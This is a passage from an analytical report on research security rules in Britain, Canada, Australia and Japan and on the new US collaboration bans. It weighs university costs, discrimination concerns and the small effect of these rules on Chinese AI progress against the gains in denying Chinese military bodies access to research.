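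Refusing people entry can also backfire by keeping in China some who would have left for good. If ten Chinese students apply for AI doctorates in Britain, refusing them all leaves China with ten researchers, while admitting them might leave it with only the three who later go home. The refusal would set China back only if each of those three would have been worth more than three home-trained researchers. The three-in-ten figure comes from one doctoral student in Texas, who was speaking to KrASIA about Chinese AI researchers in the United States, so it is little more than an impression.

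Hoover's 2026 update found that 70% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors had ended up in China. At that rate, each returnee would need to be worth only about 1.4 home-trained researchers to make up for those who stayed abroad, which is plausible. But the sample includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers, so it leaves out almost everyone who went abroad and stayed there. The true return rate is probably lower, and the lower it is, the more likely a refused visa adds to the pool DeepSeek and Moonshot hire from.

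## What do the host countries lose and gain?

Research security rules harm the host countries mainly by taking up staff time, causing delays and leading academics to abandon projects or never propose them. In return, Chinese military and intelligence bodies should get less help from the host countries' laboratories. Universities can measure some of the losses, but the gain is much harder to measure because the evidence for it is largely counts of people and institutions with military links, which don't show whether any weapon improved. Most of the evidence on both losses and gains comes from Britain.

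### Projects that no official refused

Officials refuse only a small share of applications, according to published government figures, so the larger loss may be in work that academics never propose. The University of Manchester's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* is the most direct British attempt to study this. Andrew James, Cornelia Lawson and their colleagues planned to use publication data to find British academics with collaborators abroad, survey a large number of them about research security, and interview some in depth about whether the issue had changed how they choose partners. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) paid for the study, and the international arm of Universities UK supported it.

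The resulting report came out in September 2026. It concluded that tighter measures can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration, and the academics it covered criticised the measures, according to Times Higher Education.

A strength of the method is that it starts from publication records instead of waiting for aggrieved professors to come forward. But a survey can't count the papers academics would have written under looser rules, and those who dislike the paperwork are probably more willing to answer the survey. Publication records also miss anyone the rules deterred before their first foreign project.

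Some academics may have dropped partners who were risky, as the government wanted, and a survey can't easily separate them from academics who gave up harmless work.

The Russell Group, which represents 24 research-intensive British universities, told MPs in 2026 that the cumulative paperwork deters some academics from working with China, even on projects that nobody has judged risky. It also said that large British companies had withdrawn from joint projects while foreign doctoral researchers waited for ATAS clearance.

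The submission gives no names or numbers for those withdrawals. Only about 2% of ATAS applications missed the six-week target in 2025, so either the cases are few or six weeks is too long for some companies. If six weeks is too long, the government would not fix the problem by meeting its target.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the complaint in *China and the UK economy* (November 2, 2026). According to Times Higher Education, the committee found that slow screening leads cautious universities to give up potentially valuable projects, and that a better-resourced system would let them work with China safely.

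The committee does not want Britain to loosen its rules. The ways it lists to stop sensitive technology reaching China include more money for research security and stronger powers over foreign ownership. More broadly, it says the government resumed close relations with Beijing without publishing a strategy, and has made decisions reactively and without explaining them. As a result, universities cannot predict how strict the system will be.

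Universities supplied part of the evidence behind the MPs' finding, so it does not independently confirm the universities' complaint. The Business and Trade Committee questioned a Russell Group official in June 2026 for its inquiry, then called *China and the UK economy*. He sat on the same panel as a senior figure from UKRI and the director of UK-China Transparency, a group that investigates British institutions' ties to China.

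Select committees cannot compel ministers to act. The government has until January 2, 2027, to respond, according to *UK parliamentary committee seeks China trade curbs, tariff preparations*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

### Who pays for the checking?

Canada's universities have the clearest figures for compliance work. The University of Calgary reviewed 622 applications in the first year of the STRAC policy, or about 12 a week. The federal funders handled 1,140 applications under the 2021 Guidelines in 2023-24 and refused four on security grounds. The two counts cover different rules, but they give a rough idea of how much checking is done for each refusal.

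Canada's 2022 federal budget set aside C$25 million a year for research security at universities. Western University in Ontario spent about C$760,000 of its share in 2024-25. Cost per refusal is an unfair measure of this funding, although it works out to more than C$6 million for each of the four refusals in 2023-24. Research security offices also guard against theft and hacking, and they stop some risky applications before a funder sees them, so a perfectly effective office would produce no refusals.

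Britain has no fund like Canada's. The Russell Group asked MPs for one, saying Canada's had succeeded in greatly expanding checks on partners. It added that 45% of English universities expected a deficit in 2025/26, which limits what they can spend on security staff. Richer universities can collaborate more safely because they can afford specialists who know Chinese institutions, while poorer ones may find it cheaper to refuse.

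The defence think tank RUSI agrees with the universities on this point. Its 2026 commentary *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?* argues that universities carry the operational and financial burden of a national security policy while working from ambiguous guidance. It calls on the government to reduce that burden and compensate them.

There is little good evidence on how much time academics lose. Digital Science, a research software company, surveyed 380 academics and university staff in 70 countries in 2024. Times Higher Education reported that 45% already spent more time on research security than five years earlier, and 58% expected to spend more in five years' time. The survey averaged about five respondents per country, too few to draw conclusions about Canada or Japan in particular. Digital Science also sells tools for screening research partners,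 so it benefits when universities think the task is growing.

### Strong partners are the expensive ones to lose

British researchers wrote about 750 papers with Chinese colleagues in 2000 and 16,267 in 2019, according to King's College London's *The China question*. In many high-impact subjects, joint papers made up more than a fifth of British output.

The Russell Group argues that research partnerships with China give Britain access to fields where China leads. It cites batteries, where Chinese researchers wrote 68% of the most highly cited papers between 2019 and 2023. A British battery group that drops its Chinese partners loses contact with most of the leading work, while those partners still have many other foreign collaborators. EdCentral's *Science and security* reports that RAND Europe also found that work with China contributes notably to Britain's academic excellence.

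Britain has more to lose than China from reduced collaboration on AI, though the imbalance is smaller than in batteries. Joint papers make up a much larger share of Britain's AI output than of China's, and they are better cited than purely British papers.

Britain and China would each replace some of the lost work, but Britain would probably replace less of it, because a professor in Leeds who loses a team of six doctoral students in Wuhan can't easily hire six more at home.

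Blocked deals can also leave technology unused. Some universities told the Russell Group that after the government stopped a Chinese investment, no British investor stepped in and the research was "left on a shelf". The group wants the government to consider investing in such projects itself, which seems reasonable if the technology is valuable enough to keep from China.

### Chinese students pay for much of the research

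Russell Group universities host more than 100,000 Chinese students, 73% of all those in Britain. Universities lose £2 billion on teaching British students and £6.2 billion on research, and they use surpluses from foreign students' fees to fill these gaps. Those fees help pay for British science, including work unrelated to China.

Peter Mathieson, who runs the University of Edinburgh, told MPs in April 2026 how much the university depends on foreign students. About 40% of its students come from outside Britain and about half of those are Chinese, according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *China and the UK economy* (2026). When the pandemic began, the university calculated that it could go about four years without foreign students before it had to make cuts. Mathieson said that period would now be much shorter.

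Research security rules threaten this income less than its size might suggest. Russell Group universities had 3% fewer Chinese students in 2024/25 than the year before, a fall of roughly 3,100. ATAS refused 997 students of all nationalities in 2025. Even if all of them had been Chinese and bound for Russell Group universities, that many refusals would account for only about a third of the fall. The universities offer other explanations, including competition from Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia.

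Refusal figures leave out students who never applied because the process put them off. But most fee income comes from undergraduates and taught master's students, and ATAS doesn't normally cover undergraduate degrees and covers only some master's courses.

A political rupture would do far more harm. King's College London's *The China question revisited* warns that a sudden stop in student flows and joint research would be highly damaging to Britain. It also describes Chinese doctoral students, whom ATAS does screen, as crucial to the strength of British research. Doctoral students bring in less money than master's students but do much of the work in laboratories.

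### Do the rules discriminate?

Britain's ATAS and Australia's permit rule treat people differently by nationality, while Canada and Japan base their main tests on affiliation, contracts and money.

A neutral test can still affect some researchers more than others. Those who trained in China are more likely to have had ties to a listed university, and more likely to face questions about whether those ties have really ended.

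The outcome data do not settle whether officials go further than the rules require. Canada's figures showed no fall in the success of visible minority applicants, but that category is too broad to isolate Chinese Canadians. In Australia, researchers of mainland Chinese background kept their place on winning grant teams while projects with partners in China declined. The Australian data are better evidence against ethnic bias, at least in funding, though a team can drop a Chinese partner and keep a Chinese-born professor for many reasons.

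British universities also cite as reassurance the grant rate for Chinese study visas, which was 99.8% in 2025, according to the Russell Group. That rate is of little help on this question because it mostly leaves out students whom the FCDO refused ATAS clearance. Students who need clearance must get it before they apply for a visa.

The FCDO could answer the question for its own scheme by publishing approvals and refusals by nationality and subject, without revealing anything about individual cases. A higher refusal rate for Chinese applicants would not prove prejudice, because more of them have worked at universities with defence laboratories. A fair comparison would need applicants with similar records.

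The strongest evidence of unequal harm is still the finding about scientists of Asian descent in the United States, where researchers had reason to fear prosecution.

### What the counts of military links can show

The argument that host countries gain from the rules starts with evidence that the research links exist. In 2021 the think tank Civitas found that more than half of the Russell Group's universities had research connections with Chinese manufacturers or universities tied to the military, Infobae reports. The result sounds more alarming than it is because Civitas counted universities, not projects. A university with thousands of projects is included if only one has such a connection, and a joint project on bridge corrosion counts the same as one on missile guidance.

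In 2018 work for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Joske, who later compiled its tracker of Chinese defence universities, estimated that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 military scientists and engineers to study or work abroad since 2007. He used Chinese-language sources and joint papers. His estimate is more informative than Civitas's number because these people worked for the military itself and some hid this from their hosts.

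The number is also small, at about 230 people a year worldwide over 11 years. ATAS approved more than 28,000 people in 2025 alone. A screening system meant to find such people has to check a very large number of others, and most of those it delays will be harmless.

ASPI gets a substantial part of its income from Australia's defence department, which has an interest in the subject. Strider Technologies, an American company that has reported on British universities' links with China, has a more direct commercial incentive. It sells intelligence about state-sponsored threats to companies and research organisations, and a frightening count helps advertise its services. Neither interest makes a count wrong, since outsiders can check a joint paper against its author list. The choice of which Chinese institutions qualify as military-linked is more debatable, and a broad definition can multiply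 the total for the same set of papers.

These counts cannot show harm. To show it, someone would have to trace a piece of knowledge from a British or Australian laboratory into a weapon or surveillance system, and show that the Chinese side would not have had it otherwise. Only intelligence agencies are likely to have such evidence, and MI5 published none with its alert about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI).

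At a UK Parliament hearing, an MP asked how Imperial College London could have failed to look into its partner AVIC, the state company that builds China's fighter aircraft. Fiona Quimbre, a researcher at RAND Europe, called the case "the tip of the iceberg". She said that officials can trace such links but lack information on talent programmes, start-up competitions and new kinds of donation.

In September 2022 the Guardian reported that Imperial would close its AVIC centre and another centre sponsored by a Chinese aviation materials institute, after the government refused export licences related to them. The rules worked as intended, since a weapons manufacturer lost a route to unpublished work at one of Britain's best engineering universities, but Imperial also lost two industrial sponsors.

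Some threats have nothing to do with technology. In April 2024 three Chinese officials threatened staff of Sheffield Hallam University to make it stop a research project on forced labour in China, according to RUSI's *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*. The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat* reports that the university halted the work and later apologised to Laura Murphy, the professor who led it. Visa checks and export licences would not have helped her, but the new reporting line for university leaders might have, if the university had been willing to use it.

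### Licence-free trade with allies

Australia tightened its export law in 2024, including by adding the section 10A offence, partly to satisfy the United States that its controls were comparable to American ones. In return, from September 1, 2024, the United States dropped its licence requirement for much of its defence trade with approved users in Australia and Britain, its partners in the AUKUS defence pact. Australia and Britain made matching changes. AUKUS includes joint work on AI and autonomous systems, so some of the benefit should reach laboratories in those fields.

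The benefit goes mostly to defence companies and to the minority of academics who do controlled work. A machine-learning group that publishes everything didn't need a licence before and still doesn't. No public evidence shows that Washington made the other Australian measures, such as vetoes on grants or cancelled university agreements, a condition of the deal, so those measures need a separate justification.

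Universities in all four countries may gain by looking like safe partners to American agencies and companies, especially since the US Department of War publishes its own list of problematic institutions. But nobody appears to have measured how many grants or partnerships this has brought them.

### Where universities and security officials answer each other

In 2023, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee accused British universities of providing a "rich feeding ground" for Chinese influence, Times Higher Education reported in *UK universities ‘easy’ target for Chinese infiltration* (2023). The committee thought some universities had ignored the problem because they were happy to take the money.

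Universities reply that they have changed a great deal since 2019. The Russell Group points to compulsory training for academics in high-risk fields, new systems for sorting risky projects and AI-powered doors on secure laboratories. It says Britain's approach is widely regarded as the most mature in Europe. Mathieson's evidence about tuition fees complicates this defence, because a university that could not survive losing its Chinese students has a strong motive not to offend Beijing. The Russell Group says it knows of no widespread, credible reports of universities giving in to economic pressure.

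Security commentators and universities agree more than the public argument suggests. RUSI's commentators complain that academics have "little incentive" to think about national security and that few incidents become public, so warnings go unheeded. The Russell Group asks the government to declassify more examples, for almost the same reason. It also wants officials to explain why they have blocked a project, so that universities can avoid repeating the mistake. Security agencies have a good reason to hold back, because a detailed explanation can reveal how they learned of the problem.

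An MP asked whether ministers would reform ATAS in response to the MI5 alert. On October 26, 2026, Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said there were no current plans to do so and that universities "remain responsible for due diligence" on their collaborations, according to UK Parliament's *China General Technology Research Institute* (2026).

Officials were gentler about past conduct. Mathieson told the Guardian that, in MI5's view, nobody with earlier links to CGTRI has committed an offence, because nobody had warned them (quoted by Continental Wire in *MI5 has made ‘I didn’t know’ harder*). This was sensible as well as kind, because the agency needs academics to report their old links, and they would have been much less willing if reporting led to a police interview.

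### Is the trade worth it?

Comparing the losses and gains depends on what a denied collaboration is worth, which nobody knows. A rough yardstick is the average value of the PLA's published AI contracts with research institutions, which was about $161,000 in 2023 and 2024. Canada provides C$25 million (about US$18 million) a year for university research security. If the only benefit were denying the PLA such help, the funding would have to stop the equivalent of about 110 contracts a year to match its cost.

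That seems unlikely, but the measure has serious faults. A price reflects only what the buyer paid, and a good idea for jamming radar could do damage worth thousands of times more. The Canadian money also protects against thieves, hackers and other states. On the other hand, the calculation understates the cost of protection because it leaves out what universities and academics spend of their own money.

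The losses and gains depend heavily on whom the rules target. Refusing AVIC a licence loses one university a sponsor and probably denies a weapons maker something it wanted. Checking every machine-learning project with a civilian Chinese university takes far more time, and the typical project contains little that is secret because the researchers plan to publish it. Broad checks can still catch a team like Zhang Bo's at Tsinghua, which did military and civilian work together, but only if the person checking knows what to look for, and staff in Britain's overstretched research offices often don't.

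The host countries gain almost nothing from slowing Chinese frontier AI, since the rules probably delay it by a few days a year at most. Refusing a student who wants to make language models cheaper to run therefore needs a military reason.

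## Would the rules do more if countries acted together?

Joint rules would make it harder for a Chinese defence laboratory to replace a lost foreign partner, but they would delay Chinese frontier AI by a few weeks a year at most. Canada, Britain, Australia and Japan share definitions and warnings but have no joint rule, so each decides alone whom to refuse. The United States went much further in 2026, and its lists already influence universities in other countries.

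### Where a refused group goes next

When one country refuses a Chinese group and the group finds a partner elsewhere, the rule has moved the collaboration without ending it. Economists call this substitution.

A computer-vision group at Beihang University faces different rules in each of the four countries. Canada's federal funders will not pay for a machine-learning project that includes one of its members. A British university can work with the group, even using public money, if the university's own checks find nothing it considers too risky. Australia does not bar Beihang by name, but officials may refuse a visitor's visa and the foreign minister may cancel an agreement. Japan lists Beihang, but a professor in Osaka can still work with the group on anything that needs no export licence. If the group loses its partner in Toronto, it can therefore look for another in Britain, Australia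 or Japan, or in countries outside the four, such as Singapore or Germany.

How much the group loses depends on its next-best option. Suppose the project would be worth 10 points with a partner in Edinburgh, 9 with one in Toronto or Melbourne, 8 with one in Singapore, and 7 if the group worked alone. If only Britain refuses, the group moves to Toronto and loses 1 point. If Britain, Canada and Australia all refuse, it goes to Singapore and loses 2. Even if every country refuses, it loses only 3, because it can do the work at home. That maximum loss has probably been shrinking, since papers by all-Chinese teams have caught up with the world average for citations.

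The China Initiative provides some evidence that the rules would do more if countries acted together. Chinese researchers who lost American partners found as many new ones elsewhere, but the new partners had weaker citation records. The researchers would presumably have lost more if the next-best countries had also refused them.

Chinese researchers would still have many foreign partners, though. Researchers in Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan took part in at most 36% of the computing and mathematics papers that Chinese researchers wrote with foreigners in 2019–21. Even with the United States included, about 30% or more of these papers had no author from any of the five countries. A joint ban would also benefit any country that stayed out, because its universities could choose among the Chinese co-authors and doctoral students whom the others had refused.

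### The G7, the Five Eyes and the OECD

The G7, which does not include Australia, set up a working group on research security in 2021. The group produced a shared definition of the term in 2022 and published a collection of good practices in 2024. No member has to refuse a partner, publish a list or tell the others whom it has turned down.

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and does not include Japan. Its security ministers meet regularly and issue joint statements. In October 2023 the heads of its domestic security agencies appeared together in California and launched shared advice for technology companies on protecting their inventions. The statements and advice do not bind universities. The partnership may be more useful in private, since MI5 can give Canadian or Australian agencies the name of an academic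 it is worried about, but the agencies do not publish how often they do this.

All four countries belong to the OECD, which counts and compares national policies but lets members write their own. Singapore, a bigger partner than Japan for Chinese computing researchers, belongs to none of the three bodies.

Export control is the one area where the four countries work from a common list. They all belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on which weapons and dual-use items to control and write the list into their own laws. But the list covers technologies rather than institutions and leaves out most AI research, and each government decides licence applications itself.

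### Copying the rules against money laundering

Walker-Munro's *Research security and the international collaboration dilemma* proposes a model from banking. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets minimum standards against money laundering without a binding treaty. Its members write the standards into national law and regularly review each other's compliance. Countries that fall short go on a "grey" or "black" list, so banks elsewhere know to be careful with payments involving them. A country that keeps dealing with listed countries may be listed itself.

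Trusted countries have no shared way to assess whether each other's research security protections are adequate. Walker-Munro does not want identical rules everywhere, because research that is risky in Canada may not be risky in Belgium. Countries also use different terms, with Britain using "trusted research", Australia "foreign interference" and some European countries "knowledge security".

The mutual reviews are probably the most useful part of this proposal. Reviewers would need figures that the four governments don't publish, such as STRAC refusals in Canada, visa refusals in Australia and ATAS refusals by nationality in Britain. Even a confidential exchange of these figures would show each government whether the people it refuses turn up in another country.

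The penalty would be much harder to copy. A grey listing hurts because banks everywhere need access to the same payment system. A country with lax research checks would face nothing similar unless the others stopped working with its universities, and Canada is unlikely to do that to Britain. American grant money is the closest thing research has to a shared payment system.

### The American lists grow

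On July 8, 2026, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, announced that it would ban the use of its money to collaborate with any organisation on US restricted-party lists. It had previously decided such cases one by one, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026).

The ban would also cover employees of the listed organisations, according to NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. Senior researchers on a project could not hold a post at a listed organisation or take its support during the grant, and would have to certify this when they applied. NSF decided that safeguards were no longer sufficient, which is also the basis of Canada's STRAC policy. Unlike Canada, it did not limit the ban to sensitive fields, so the ban would apply equally to studies of earthquakes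 and neural networks.

Ohio State University counts 12 lists that the NSF ban covers. The institutions on them include some of China's best-known research universities, such as Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China, according to Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won’t Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026). One of the lists is the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies that it links to the Chinese military, according to *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to that list in June, as The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* reports. An American professor therefore could not use an NSF grant to work with an Alibaba engineer, whereas Canada's STRAC policy names no commercial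 AI developer.

The NSF ban was not yet in force in early December 2026. NSF had promised only to act in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, and had tied the ban to new grant guidance that it was still drafting. Some early reports mistakenly gave October 1 as the start date. The first draft drew more than 3,000 comments, according to FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies. The revised draft, which was open for comment until November 27, ties the ban to named lists and lets grant holders keep attending international conferences that share scientific information openly. On December 4, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) still described the restrictions as a proposal.

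NSF's July announcement also did not define "research collaboration". The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warns that the term might include joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data. A university that knowingly or recklessly signed a false certification could face penalties under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government.

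The Pentagon keeps a separate list of foreign research institutions under Section 1286 of a 2019 defence law. Thomson Reuters' *United States issues updated Section 1286 list of foreign institutions* (2026) reports that the July 23, 2026, edition names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. New entries include Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, neither of which is on Canada's list. Since fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research that involves a listed institution, according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*. Australia's permit rule, by contrast, exempts fundamental research.

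In August the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their foreign research ties or risk losing federal money, according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). Virginia Tech had planned to let students finish its joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University by 2029, but will now close it at the end of this academic year.

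The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", which could mean far fewer than 80 ended partnerships. Some involved organisations that were not on the list, according to the official announcement reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. Officials praised seven universities for going "above and beyond". British academics complain of a chilling effect when researchers drop permitted work out of caution, but the Pentagon counted such caution as a success.

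More restrictions may follow. A Republican lawmaker asked the Pentagon in October to add 58 Chinese schools and 62 laboratories to the list, according to The Straits Times' *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would bar all federally funded research collaboration with listed organisations.

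A White House proposal from May was broader still and would have blocked federally funded collaboration with a wide range of countries, according to *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026). Congress has stopped the White House from finalising it before December 11 (Legal 500, *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance*, 2026), and NSF has for now dropped its plan to follow it.

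### An American grant in Toronto

NSF funds joint work with all four countries. One notice, republished by the grant-search service Granted AI, lists Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain among the preferred partners for quantum research. Another invites joint AI proposals from Australia, India, Japan and the United States.

Suppose a professor in Toronto is a senior member of an NSF-funded project on training AI models cheaply, and her regular co-author works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Canadian rules would let him join the project. If NSF's ban took effect as drafted, she could not bring him in, and she would have to give up any honorary post at his university until the grant ended. She could still write papers with him on a project that only Canada funded. It is unclear whether the ban would apply to her if Canada paid for her half of the NSF project.

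If many Canadian universities checked every partner against the American lists, whoever funded the work, they would avoid institutions that Ottawa chose not to list. A small research office may find this the simplest approach. In July the University of Regina's *Newsline Research Security* (2026) advised researchers with NSF money to check whether their partners were on American lists. A week later the university passed on the news about Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong and recommended reviewing partners' affiliations before any international collaboration.

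Something similar may have happened in Australia, if Walker-Munro is right that an American listing prompted the cancellation of the Australian National University's agreement with Shandong University. But there is no public count of researchers in the four countries who have American grants, so any estimate of this pressure is a guess.

On October 23, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "coercing US research institutions to take sides", The Straits Times reports. A middle power that adopted the American lists could expect the same complaint and would be less able to resist it.

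### Better relations, same rules

Canada's research rules do not seem to have softened since Prime Minister Mark Carney went to China in January 2026 and signed agreements on trade, business and travel. He spoke of a "recalibrated" relationship after years of strain, according to Global News' *Canada can’t be ‘naive’ to China’s transnational repression threat* (2026). Research rules do not appear among the agreements. Canada's list of foreign institutions still had 103 entries in March, and there is no sign that the government has loosened the STRAC policy since.

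The agreements may still affect research a little. In February China dropped its visa requirement for Canadian tourists and business visitors staying up to 30 days, at least until the end of 2026. This may make it easier for a Canadian professor to visit a co-author in Hangzhou. Joint papers with China have tended to increase after such changes, though there was no clear increase in countries with strong research systems.

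Australia's relations with China had been improving since 2022, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese visited China in July 2025. The government still cancelled two Chinese university agreements in August 2026 and widened its veto power ten days later.

Japan's relations with China, by contrast, worsened. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, and Beijing advised its citizens not to travel to Japan. Japan had widened its export rules a month earlier and had been planning its new research checks since 2024, so the dispute did not cause either, though it may have made them harder to reverse.

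Britain too chose fields for cooperation with China without changing any of its checks. None of the four countries appears to have loosened a research rule in return for better relations.

### What joint action could change

The earlier upper bound for frontier AI can be extended to more countries on the same assumptions, including that foreign co-authors do a quarter of the work on joint papers:

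| Countries that refuse all joint work | Share of China's computing and maths papers, at most | Share of the work | Delay to a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Britain, Australia and Japan | 11.7% | 2.9% | 11 days |
| The same four and the United States | 23.0% | 5.8% | 22 days |
| Every country | 32.8% | 8.2% | 33 days |

Even on these assumptions, which exaggerate the effect, a worldwide boycott would set Chinese AI back by only about a month a year. The table leaves out training abroad, which may matter more than joint papers, especially in the United States. It also leaves out what the boycotting countries would lose.

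Joint action has more effect on chips than on university training because only a few companies make the most advanced chipmaking machines. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some of these machines in 2023, after the United States did, and China had few other places to buy them. Universities in dozens of countries, including China, can teach machine learning.

Cooperation could do more to keep knowledge from Chinese military and security bodies, because there are fewer of them and some of the knowledge they want is unpublished. The easiest step would be to share warnings. MI5 warned British universities about the China General Technology Research Institute, but a Chinese laboratory that takes the institute's money can still approach a professor in Melbourne or Osaka. If all four governments issued the same warning on the same day, the laboratory would have fewer unsuspecting partners.

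The next step would be a short shared list of defence laboratories. It would miss teams that do military work inside civilian departments, but the four countries could agree on it more easily than on the American lists, because none of them would have to stop working with Fudan.
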